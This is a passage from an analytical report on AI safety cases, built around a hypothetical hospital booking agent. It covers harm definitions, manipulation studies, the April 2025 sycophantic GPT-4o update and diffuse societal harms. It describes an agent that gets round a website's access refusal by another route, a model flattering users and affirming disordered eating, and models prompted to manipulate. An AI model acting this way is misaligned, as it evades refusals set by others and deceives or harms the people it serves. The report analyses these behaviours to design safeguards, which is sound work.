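The hospital can use the Medicare case to check its own clauses for gaps. Suppose its agent needs a test result, and an outside laboratory's website blocks the request. The agent finds another way in and reads some program files, but no patient's record. Nobody is hurt, so the agent hasn't exceeded the limit on serious harm. Nor has it broken any of the three prohibitions, which concern labels, patients' records, and its own permissions and log. It would have broken the scope clause only if the annex specified what the agent may do on the laboratory's website, rather than just listing the website as a tool.

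The hospital should therefore add a fourth prohibition:

> (4) After any computer system refuses the agent access, the agent tries to get the same information from that system in another way without a staff member's approval. The rule also applies to tests in which the agent can reach a real system.

This would create some unnecessary work, since many refusals have routine causes such as an expired login. If one task in 2,000 met a refusal, staff would have 500 a month to deal with, which would take about 42 hours at five minutes each. The hospital could reduce the number by renewing logins before they expire, and the remaining refusals would be worth checking.

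## Harms that are not physical

A patient asks the hospital's agent to email her the result of a pregnancy test. The agent opens her record, as the task requires, but sends the result to an old address she shared with her former husband, who reads it.

The patient was not physically injured, and the hospital has broken none of its clauses. Its limit covers only death and permanent injury. The agent may open only the records of patients named in its task, and this task named her. The model, tools, permissions, clinics and languages all match the annex. The hospital banned the agent from opening the wrong record to protect privacy, but it never listed disclosure as a loss, so nobody looked for other ways it could happen. STPA would not have helped, because it starts from losses that somebody has already named.

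### What counts as harm

Engineers and lawmakers have defined harm in several ways, and not all of them include harm that isn't physical. Koopman and Widen compare some of the definitions used for self-driving vehicles. ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions in road vehicles, and ISO 21448 both define harm as physical injury or damage to persons. UL 4600 uses the term "loss", which also covers damage to property or the environment and the injury or death of animals. Koopman and Widen propose a broader definition of loss that also includes "negative societal externalities", meaning harm that a system does to the society around it.

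The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" to include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The definition also includes any infringement of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights, even if the infringement causes no serious damage. In effect, the Act combines severity thresholds with a prohibited state.

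Only the AI Act could apply to a hospital, but a hospital could borrow any of these definitions for its safety case:

| Definition | Result emailed to the former husband | Robotaxi delays a fire engine, no proven injury |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, harm | Not covered | Not covered |
| UL 4600, loss | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| Koopman and Widen, loss | Covered | Covered |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | Probably covered, if the email broke data protection law | Probably not covered |

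The Act's duty to report serious incidents falls mainly on providers of high-risk systems. An agent that books appointments and answers messages might not count as high-risk, but the hospital could still use the Act's definition of a serious incident.

### Robotaxis in the way of fire engines

ISO 26262 would exclude most of the 74 cases in which San Francisco's fire department said robotaxis had interfered with its work. None led to a proven injury, and a robotaxi that stops because it can't handle a situation is often doing what its designers intended, which is not a malfunction. ISO 21448 covers hazards without a malfunction, but it too requires physical harm.

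An engineer could include the obstructions under the narrow definition by arguing that a delayed ambulance might lead to a death, since risk includes harm that hasn't happened yet. But someone would then have to estimate how often a delay of a few minutes is fatal, and a robotaxi company has little reason to pay for that research. Under Koopman and Widen's definition, the delay itself is a loss, so the company can count delays from the first day and try to reduce them.

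Koopman and Widen's definition of risk also includes patterns of losses, which an analyst can miss when looking at one event at a time. Of the 74 incidents, 11 happened near the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district that is also one of the busiest places in the country for emergency crews. They find this concerning. Nobody can tell whether robotaxis obstruct crews there more often per call without knowing the district's share of the city's emergency calls, but its residents bear an unusual share of the delays either way.

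Overall figures can hide a similar shift in harm. Suppose a city has 100 road deaths a year, 15 of them pedestrians, and self-driving vehicles cut the total to 50 but double pedestrian deaths to 30. Many people would not accept this result, but it would count as a success under a safety case that limited only total deaths.

The broader definition is hard to apply because it includes effects that no engineer can test for before launch. One of Koopman and Widen's examples is robotaxis attracting passengers away from public transport, which is much safer than any car. They accept that vehicle designers can't analyse every effect on a city, and suggest writing rules to address some of them. For example, a rule might require a robotaxi to leave the traffic lanes whenever a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, even if the robotaxi's software detects no risk of a collision. A reviewer can check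 whether a robotaxi follows that rule without estimating any social harm.

### Manipulation

Manipulation is harder to reduce to a rule because the victim may have no injury and may never notice. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. Persuasion is broader and includes honest argument.

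OpenAI made persuasion one of four tracked risks in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. It removed persuasion in April 2025 and said it would deal with the risk through its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now be treating persuasion as a broader societal and regulatory issue.

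OpenAI's decision to remove persuasion is easier to understand given its severity threshold and its rule that a harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. A manipulated election could do enormous damage without obvious deaths or financial losses, and people can change their minds again. The criteria are therefore more likely to cover harms that resemble accidents and attacks. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether the framework's replacement will include persuasion again.

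OpenAI's other policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, brings back manipulation as a risk, with election interference as an example. It does so because the EU's code of practice names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies signing its safety chapter must assess. OpenAI sets capability tiers for the other three risks but not for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release often works better for this risk than testing before release. That may be true of influence campaigns, which involve many accounts and messages that no test of a single model would reveal. But without a threshold, a reviewer cannot tell when the risk has become unacceptable.

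In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches this level if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. This at least sets a threshold, although "substantially" and "severe" leave the company plenty of room for interpretation.

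### Measuring persuasion

OpenAI also requires that a tracked risk be measurable, and there is now good evidence that persuasive power can be measured. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

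Across the first two experiments, AI moved opinions 13.9 points more than the neutral chat did. In the first, debaters who had competed at world championships moved opinions 6.0 points less than AI did. For the second, debaters had coaching that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, but they still moved opinions 4.1 points less than AI did. In the third, AI moved opinions 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

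AI's persuasive advantage over coached debaters seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the debaters. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

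The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions was temporary. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. This gives some support to OpenAI's view that persuasion doesn't fit its criteria, since a shift in opinion that mostly fades is neither permanent nor clearly catastrophic. But people may act before the effect fades. Someone persuaded the day before an election would vote while the effect is still strong,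 and someone persuaded to transfer money may never get it back.

The experiments measure persuasion but do not show whether it causes harm. Giving to a children's charity is usually good, and the participants were paid volunteers whose policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, longer than many people would spend on a political message from a stranger. A developer could set a capability threshold at, for example, 15 points, but to assess harm it would still need to know who would use the model, whom they would try to persuade, and for what purpose.

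A threshold that applies only to the largest models would also miss some of the risk. AISI's *How do AI models persuade* reports that an earlier study covered 19 models and more than 700 political issues. University of Oxford (2025) quotes one of its researchers, Kobi Hackenburg, as saying that developers can tune very small, widely available models to be as persuasive as massive ones.

### Manipulative methods and harmful results

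Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind separate the harm in the process of manipulation from the harm in its outcome. Lying to someone to get a signature is wrong even if the person refuses to sign. A prohibition suits the process and a limit suits the outcome, because a reviewer can look for a forbidden tactic in a transcript, but measuring the effect on people requires an experiment.

The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, tried to influence participants' views on public policy, investments or health supplements. They told the model to use manipulative tactics with one group. They gave it a hidden goal with another group but did not ask for such tactics. A control group read cards that also favoured one side.

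In the policy conversations, an AI judge checked for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of the model's responses when the model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was not. Yet the two versions did not have significantly different effects on participants' views or actions. On investments, the manipulative version did more to strengthen opinions that people already held. Results for Indian participants differed significantly from those for British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons.

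A developer therefore can't infer a model's effect from the number of tactics it uses, or assume that a test result from London holds in Delhi. A complete safety case would need a rule for each kind of harm. The evidence on outcomes is weaker, since the funds and supplements were fictitious and the researchers could not ethically cause serious harm to measure it.

### An argument that begins with ethics

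Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York (2025) start from ethics and treat the avoidance of harm as one principle among several. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* proposes a "balanced, integrated and grounded" argument. Its top level is an ethical argument about whether people should use the system at all. The next level is a safety argument about the whole system, including the people who work with it, followed by arguments about the AI models inside.

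The ethical argument follows a pattern called principles-based ethics assurance (PRAISE), which uses four principles from medical ethics. The developer argues that the system does good, causes no unjustified harm and respects human autonomy. The fourth principle, justice, combines the other three. Its main claim is that benefits, tolerable remaining risks and tolerable constraints on autonomy are distributed equitably among everyone affected. To support this claim, the developer argues that no group is in an unacceptable position, such as bearing risk without any benefit, and that the system does not entrench existing inequalities. The developer must also justify its trade-offs, and transparency supports the whole argument.

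Habli and colleagues give the example of a robot that helps disabled people dress at home. The robot has to monitor someone who is partly undressed, and a support team can check on the system. More monitoring might help the team respond to a fall sooner, but it would intrude further on the user's privacy and dignity. A safety case limited to physical injury would favour as much monitoring as possible, whereas the York argument requires the developer to justify the intrusion.

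The claim about groups that bear only risk is the most useful one for the hospital. Suppose 60,000 of its 400,000 patients always telephone instead of messaging the agent, but the agent can still open their records. These patients bear a privacy risk and may get no benefit. The hospital could show that they benefit from shorter telephone queues, or it could remove the agent's access to their records.

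The approach's weakness is that "equitable" and "tolerable" do not specify what would refute the claim. A hospital could call the misdirected email regrettable but tolerable in exchange for faster results. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements. They point to one that derives rules from social, legal and ethical norms and looks for conflicts between them. Until a developer writes such rules, the argument is better at explaining why an outcome matters than at identifying a failure.

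### Does a right belong under a limit or a prohibition?

The case for prohibiting privacy violations outright is that a right protects one person from being sacrificed for the convenience of everyone else. A hospital that allowed itself ten leaked records a year would be giving up the privacy of ten patients who never agreed to that. Koopman and Widen make a related point about a vehicle that rolls through stop signs. Even if a study found that this prevented rear-end collisions, people would probably still consider the risk unreasonable, because the company had automated a violation of the law. They think the usual calculation of probability times severity works best where money is a morally acceptable remedy. Money is a poor remedy for a leaked record because it cannot make a patient's former husband forget what he has read.

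The argument for limiting rights violations rather than banning them outright is that rights conflict and mistakes happen. A hospital that never let anyone open a record without the patient's permission could not check an unconscious patient's record for allergies. European human rights law bans torture absolutely, but it lets the state interfere with privacy if the interference is lawful, necessary and proportionate. Hospital staff also send letters to wrong addresses, and an agent that did so far less often would protect privacy better than they do.

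Investigators tested the NHS's never events by asking whether a strong barrier exists to prevent each one, and the same test works for privacy. Software can refuse to send a result to an address that the patient hasn't confirmed, so the hospital can prohibit that. The hospital can't know whether somebody else reads a confirmed inbox, so it needs to set a maximum acceptable rate for the disclosures that remain. Even without a perfect barrier, it should prohibit deliberate violations, such as an agent deceiving patients to fill empty appointments, because no rate of these is acceptable.

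### Whether a wider definition weakens safety

Feakins and colleagues note that engineers have traditionally called a system safety-critical if its failure could kill people or cause significant damage to property or the environment. Security cases have historically been separate from safety cases, despite efforts to combine them. One reason to define "safety" narrowly is that a person who can judge a braking system may know little about discrimination law. Another is that privacy already has its own regulators.

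Another reason is that many small harms can outweigh a few large ones. Suppose the hospital used a single score, with 1,000 points for each death or permanent injury and one point for each misdirected message. An agent that caused 0.1 deaths or permanent injuries and 500 misdirected messages a year would score 600. Halving the misdirected messages would remove 250 points, whereas preventing every death and permanent injury would remove only 100. A hospital that used this score to set its safety budget would therefore put reducing misdirected messages ahead of preventing deaths and permanent injuries.

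On the other side, Koopman and Widen warn that companies focused on compliance have a strong incentive to interpret a standard in whatever way costs least. A company that defines harm as injury can ignore 74 obstructed emergency crews, and preventing such obstructions may be nobody else's job. Safety measures can also cause non-physical harms, as the dressing robot's monitoring does, so a developer that leaves those harms out gets a false picture of its safeguards. Respect for autonomy also supports physical safety, since a nurse can correct the agent's mistakes only if able to overrule it.

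Combining harms into one score is more dangerous than listing more of them. Ibrahim Habli worked on both the York proposal and the criticism by Feakins and colleagues. The two are compatible because the York proposal keeps a separate argument for system safety below the ethical one. The hospital can likewise give privacy its own clause and evidence, without letting a good privacy record excuse a death or a good safety record excuse a privacy breach.

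### The misdirected email

The hospital could add a fifth prohibition and a separate limit:

> (5) The agent sends a patient's health information to an address that the patient has not confirmed in the past year, or tells a patient that an appointment is urgent or scarce when the hospital's records show otherwise.
>
> Under the privacy limit, no more than five of the agent's messages a year may reveal health information to the wrong person in any other way. The hospital must tell each patient concerned within three days. It may not offset these disclosures against lives saved or time gained.

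The prohibition would have stopped the email to the former husband. It also covers false urgency, one manipulative tactic that a reviewer can check for by comparing a message with the booking system. If the agent sends 60,000 test results a year and 1% of the addresses are unconfirmed, staff would have to spend 50 hours a year contacting 600 patients, at five minutes each.

The hospital could also test the privacy limit much sooner than its limit on deaths. The privacy limit of five disclosures in 60,000 results is one in 12,000, so by the rule of three the hospital would need about 36,000 results without a wrong delivery, which is roughly seven months of use. That assumes the hospital hears about every wrong delivery, but someone who reads another person's result has little reason to report it. The hospital would need to ask a sample of patients whether anyone else had seen their results,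 and allow for those who never found out.

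## Harms spread over many people or many years

Diffuse harm consists of many small or slow effects, none large enough to count as an accident. Suppose that after the hospital's agent has been working for a year, an analyst finds that patients who write in a second language wait a day and a half longer than other patients with equally urgent problems. When receptionists made the bookings, the gap was half a day. The agent makes 30,000 bookings a year for these patients, so together they have waited an extra 30,000 days. Yet nobody can identify a wrong booking, because a receptionist might also have offered any one of those appointments.

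None of the hospital's clauses covers these delays. If a day's delay raised a patient's chance of dying by 1 in 3 million, the expected number of deaths would be 0.01 a year, a tenth of the hospital's limit. The agent never entered a prohibited state, since slightly later appointments don't become a violation at any particular moment. It also stayed within its scope, using the listed model version in the listed clinics and languages.

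Laws and company policies have the same gap. California's SB 53 covers only harm from a single incident, and OpenAI's framework covers only harm that is immediate or impossible to remedy. Waiting times that grow over a year are not immediate, and the hospital could correct them at any point, but only if somebody notices the increase.

### A small share of 800 million people

A risk that looks trivial to each user can be large in total. HSE treats a yearly chance of death below one in a million as broadly acceptable. If a chatbot exposed each of its 800 million users to a one-in-a-million risk, it would kill about 800 people a year. That is 16 times the 50-person threshold in California's definition, but the deaths would not come from a single incident.

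OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* gives a figure of roughly 800 million weekly users, so this is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users may be unusually attached to ChatGPT and that 0.07%, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people belong to more than one group, so these numbers can't be added to get a total.

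These are estimates of how many people are in distress, not how many ChatGPT has harmed. Many of these people would have been in distress without ChatGPT. To estimate the harm, OpenAI would need to know how often a reply left someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. If that happened to one in 1,000 of the 1.2 million, 1,200 people a week would be harmed. If replies also persuaded one in 500 to seek help they would not otherwise have sought, 2,400 people a week would benefit. Neither effect would change the 0.15% prevalence.

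Even the prevalence is uncertain, because a small error rate can greatly distort the estimate when the condition is rare. Suppose the true share is 0.1% of users, and OpenAI's software detects 90% of them but also flags 0.06% of everyone else. The software would flag 0.15% of users, and 40% of those flagged, about 480,000 people, would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives.

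OpenAI also estimates that a model update cut unsatisfactory replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it gives no absolute rate for ordinary use. The updated model met the company's standards in 91% of deliberately difficult test conversations, up from 77%. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary traffic, so outsiders cannot calculate how many unsatisfactory replies remain.

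### The sycophantic update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI trains its models to score well on several reward signals, which rate their responses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

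Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, including some of the model's behaviour, and the results generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new version and compare their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's guidelines for model behaviour discourage sycophancy, but its release process had no specific test for it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, rather than harm to the people a model flatters.

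OpenAI went with the numbers despite its testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as expected, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

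According to OpenAI, the updated GPT‑4o validated users' doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which it supplied. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. OpenAI did not estimate in either of its accounts how many of them the update harmed.

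A scope-limited definition would have required OpenAI to reassess the changed model, but OpenAI did assess it, and the update passed. A ban on flattery would not have helped either, because every chatbot occasionally flatters someone. The problem was how often the new version did it, so the definition needed to limit the rate of flattery, which OpenAI was not measuring. It was measuring approval, which is a poor way to detect a harm that people enjoy. In its first account, OpenAI likewise said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

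OpenAI then changed its launch criteria, promising to treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability or a flawed personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B tests look good. It added sycophancy tests to the release process and planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. These changes are an improvement, but OpenAI did not say how much sycophancy would block a launch. The April update was also unusually easy to notice. An update that increased sycophancy a tenth as much might have stayed in use for months.

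### Adding up tiny doses of radiation

Radiation protection has dealt with diffuse harm for decades. A dose too small to make anyone ill may still slightly raise the chance of cancer years later, and doctors can't usually tell which cancers it caused. Most national rules draw on advice from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), which assumes that risk rises in proportion to dose, even at low doses. *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* puts the harm, mainly from cancer, at about 5% per sievert, a unit of dose that allows for the effects of different kinds of radiation on different organs.

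If risk is proportional to dose, planners can add up different people's doses to get a collective dose. Suppose ten workers could repair a reactor part and receive 10 millisieverts each, or 100 workers could share the job and receive 2 millisieverts each. The first plan has a collective dose of 0.1 person-sieverts and the second 0.2, so the first should cause half as much harm in total. But each worker in the first plan would bear five times the risk of each worker in the second. *Use of dose quantities in radiological protection* (Harrison, Balonov and colleagues, 2021), a later ICRP publication, recommends using the collective dose together with the distribution of individual doses to make this kind of choice.

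The same arithmetic could produce a death toll for a tiny exposure. If 800 million people each received a millionth of a sievert, the collective dose would be 800 person-sieverts, and at 5% per sievert the radiation would seriously harm 40 of them. ICRP advises against this calculation. Harrison and colleagues explain that when extremely low doses reach very large populations, the results are so uncertain that they are "more misleading than informative".

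One reason is that nobody has observed the risk of a millionth of a sievert. Scientists extrapolate it from larger doses, and if the true risk were zero or twice as high, the estimate of 40 would become 0 or 80. About 40% of Americans develop cancer at some point, according to WXXI News' *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). At that rate, 320 million of the 800 million people would get cancer anyway, and chance alone would typically move the total by about 14,000 in either direction. No study could detect an extra 40 cases by counting. A collective dose can therefore justify a precaution in advance, even though it can't prove afterwards that anyone died.

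Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed dropping the duty to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), while still treating harm as proportional to dose. ALARA is the radiation counterpart of ALARP. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to telling drivers to go as slowly as reasonably achievable below the speed limit. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, warned that companies would lose an incentive to maintain practices that protect people. His concern is especially relevant to diffuse harm because, if there is no safe dose, many doses below the limit can together do considerable harm.

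An AI developer can use the idea of collective dose, from radiation protection, for planning. If two versions of a model are otherwise equally good but one encourages delusions half as often, the developer should release that one, and doesn't need to know how many people it would protect. Predicting the total harm would be much harder, because flattery, unlike radiation, has no unit of measurement. No one knows, either, whether 1,000 flattering replies do the same harm spread across 1,000 people as they do when one lonely person receives them all. The second case could be far worse, so a developer should report how many users receive a great deal of flattery as well as the average per user.

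### When small harms weaken a whole society

Some researchers think that harms of this kind could add up to a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts this gradual route to human extinction or irreversible decline with the decisive event that most writers imagine, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who uses "catastrophe" for a single decisive event "rather than any combination of events that is bad in sum". Ord's definition excludes diffuse harm, as California's does.

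Her alternative is accumulative risk, in which a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens markets, democratic institutions and social trust. Eventually a modest shock causes failures that spread from one system to the next until society collapses. Her main scenario includes manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations. These problems are already familiar, and ethicists usually treat them separately from existential risk.

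*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a similar risk that doesn't need a final shock. It argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI systems take over more of the work in each. Employers would need fewer people, AI would produce more of what people read and watch, and governments could run effectively with less participation from citizens. Ordinary incentives would be enough to cause this, without any hostile AI system or single technical breakthrough. It could also happen while every company involved met the terms of its own safety case every year.

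Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts treat society as too passive. They include feedback that makes the problem worse, such as one weakened institution weakening another, but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People who dislike what AI is doing to them may organise, strike, vote or refuse to use it. Their response also depends on how they interpret events, much as depositors who believe a sound bank will fail can cause it to fail. He therefore expects conflict and sudden reversals rather than the steady decline that both accounts describe.

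This is a strong objection to the forecast of a smooth decline. The sycophantic update is a small example of the feedback Jedlička has in mind, since users complained and OpenAI reversed the change within days. But those users could see what had changed, and one company could undo it. People who gradually lose work to the products of dozens of companies may not see what has changed, and there may be no single company that can undo it. Jedlička still thinks the most serious disruption may come from social conflict over AI, even before the most advanced systems arrive.

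Kasirzadeh refers to critical thresholds that accumulating harms might cross, and suggests setting them from risk assessments, past trends, expert opinion and regular monitoring, but she leaves the values to other work. Until someone supplies those values, no observation would show that a society had crossed a threshold. Accumulative risk is therefore a good reason to monitor society, but a developer cannot yet test a claim about it in a safety case.

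### Indicators and action levels

A developer could start by monitoring a population-level indicator, a figure measured across all its users or everyone its product affects, and set an action level at which it must act. Radiation authorities already use something similar, called a reference level. If doses exceed that level despite the planned protection, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) says that someone should investigate why, but that this alone need not lead to regulatory action. Reference levels are used for radon, a radioactive gas that collects in homes without any accident and often without anyone to blame. In 2007, the ICRP advised countries to set their own level for homes, no higher than 10 millisieverts a year, and to keep trying to reduce exposure below it.

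OpenAI could do the same with its estimate of the share of users who are emotionally reliant. For example, if the share rose from 0.15% to 0.18%, it might investigate, and if the share reached 0.25%, it might restrict the feature responsible (both action levels are invented). Investigation should come first because the share can rise without any feature causing it, such as when many lonely users who were already attached to another chatbot join.

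The developer also has to keep measuring the same thing. OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be comparable with past ones because it is still refining its definitions and methods. That is reasonable for research, but changing the definition could hide an alarming rise. A developer should run the old and new methods side by side for several months before switching. OpenAI has made a useful addition to its standard safety tests for future models by including emotional reliance, but those tests assess the model's replies, not how users fare over a year.

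### Comparison with a baseline

A developer can learn little from an indicator unless it knows what the figure would have been without the product. Harrison and colleagues similarly advise judging predicted health effects against background rates of disease. A software company can make such a comparison more easily than a nuclear plant operator, because it can withhold an update from a random group of users and compare them with everyone else. OpenAI made this kind of comparison in its A/B test but measured the wrong outcome.

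The groups must also be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.15% to 0.165% of users, at the usual level of statistical significance, a company would need about 1.1 million people in each group. With 10,000 in each, it would expect 15 cases in one and 16 or 17 in the other, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. ChatGPT has enough users for the larger test, but most hospitals don't have enough patients.

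If a developer compares each monthly version of a product with the last and allows it to be 2% worse, the product can be 27% worse after a year without any version failing the test. A fixed baseline prevents this, although it becomes less relevant as the world changes. Once nearly everyone uses chatbots, there may also be no comparable non-users left. Developers and public authorities therefore need to collect baseline data before a product spreads.

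### Approval that expires

Time-limited approval leads to a review even if there has been no accident or alarm. The hospital's safety case already expires after 12 months. To address diffuse harm, renewal should require the hospital to present a year's data and argue again that the agent is safe enough. A year without accidents would not be sufficient evidence, because diffuse harm does not cause accidents.

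This remedy is weakest against very slow harms, which may not appear in the first five reviews. By the time they do, people may depend on the system. A hospital that has dismissed its receptionists can hardly refuse to renew the agent's approval, even if the data show harm. The hospital should therefore keep enough trained staff to take over, just as OpenAI could withdraw its April update in about a day because it still had the previous version.

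Comparison with a baseline seems the most important of these remedies, because only a comparison can separate the harm a product causes from existing distress. Without a baseline, an action level may trigger a response to the wrong problem, and a yearly renewal can become a formality.

### Harms that no single developer can rule out

Even a perfect comparison of one product's users would miss harm that many products cause together. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single responsible agent or defining event. In one pathway, the widespread use of capable AI pushes people out of paid work until they can't afford basic necessities. Much of the risk management would then have to come from how society adopts AI and supports people who lose their income.

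A developer can take responsibility for its own model's replies, but not for total unemployment, the reliability of public information as a whole, or a government's dependence on AI from several suppliers. Suppose ten companies each promise that their product will not raise unemployment by more than half a percentage point, and each product raises it by 0.4 points. Unemployment then rises by four points even though every company has kept its promise.

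Radiation rules avoid this problem for individual doses because ICRP's limits apply to a person's total dose from all regulated sources, with an exception for medical patients. An equivalent rule for AI would require someone to measure the combined effect and decide how much each company may contribute. No company could do this with only its own data. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call for international coordination, regulation and more data collection.

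A developer's safety case should still include what the developer does know, such as how many people use the product and which jobs it can do. It should also list the society-wide harms that it does not cover. Otherwise a reader could mistake a claim about one product for a claim that AI as a whole is safe.

### Waiting times at the hospital

The hospital is responsible for its own appointments, so it can do something about the gap in waiting times. It could add this clause:

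> Every three months, an analyst who does not work on the agent must compare the waiting times of patients who write in a second language with those of other patients whose problems are equally urgent. The baseline remains the half-day gap measured in the year before the agent started. If the gap reaches one day, the hospital must find out why within 30 days. If it reaches a day and a half, the agent has failed, and receptionists must make these patients' bookings until the safety board approves a correction. The board must review these comparisons before renewing the agent's yearly approval.

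If the gap had widened by a quarter of a day every three months, the hospital would have started investigating after six months, when the gap reached one day. The figures are also reliable enough to act on. If the agent makes 300,000 bookings a year and waiting times typically vary by about ten days from patient to patient, chance alone would move the quarterly gap by only about 0.12 days, much less than the half-day increase that starts an investigation.

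A wider gap could have a cause other than the agent, such as the closure of a clinic with many interpreters. To test whether the agent was responsible, the hospital could send one booking in 20, chosen at random, to receptionists. They would spend 1,250 hours a year on these bookings, at five minutes each, and the hospital would need about two and a half years to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-day difference between the gap in the receptionists' bookings and the gap in the agent's. That is far too slow for the clause's 30-day deadline, so the hospital should check simpler explanations first and run the experiment only if none of them fits.

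The clause also protects only the group chosen for comparison. The hospital could add older patients, disabled patients and people who live far from a clinic, but each added comparison raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the hospital would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in any given quarter. For the added groups, it could wait for a second quarter's figures before investigating, unless the first gap was very large.

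## Who decides what counts as unacceptable

The hospital chose every number in its clauses itself, including 0.1 serious harms a year and a gap of a day and a half in waiting times. Another hospital could choose one serious harm a year and a gap of a week, and its safety case would be just as coherent. No test can show which hospital is right. The choice depends on how much harm people are prepared to accept, so it matters who makes it.

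Sometimes a regulator sets the criterion and the company has to show that it meets it, as with the aviation limit of one in a billion. Sometimes the company proposes a criterion and a regulator judges the proposal. British nuclear safety falls between the two. The Office for Nuclear Regulation publishes target levels, but the operator has to argue that its plant is safe enough. In other cases the company both sets the criterion and decides whether it has met it. UL 4600, the standard for autonomous vehicles, allows this by letting the safety case define what "acceptable" means. AI developers' safety policies also began this way, and California's SB 53 mainly requires developers to follow the policies they have written.

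### The European code, step by step

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to control large-scale, or "systemic", risks. They can comply by following a code of practice. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

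The safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out a procedure that ends in a decision about release:

1. The company identifies the systemic risks from its model. It must include the four that the code names, which are weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
2. For each risk, it defines tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
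3. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must also justify why that method works. These are its acceptance criteria.
4. It tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm. A verbal rating such as "moderate" is enough.
5. It applies the criteria with a safety margin, which allows for errors in the tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail.
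6. It proceeds only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.
7. It sends the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, a report that justifies the decision.

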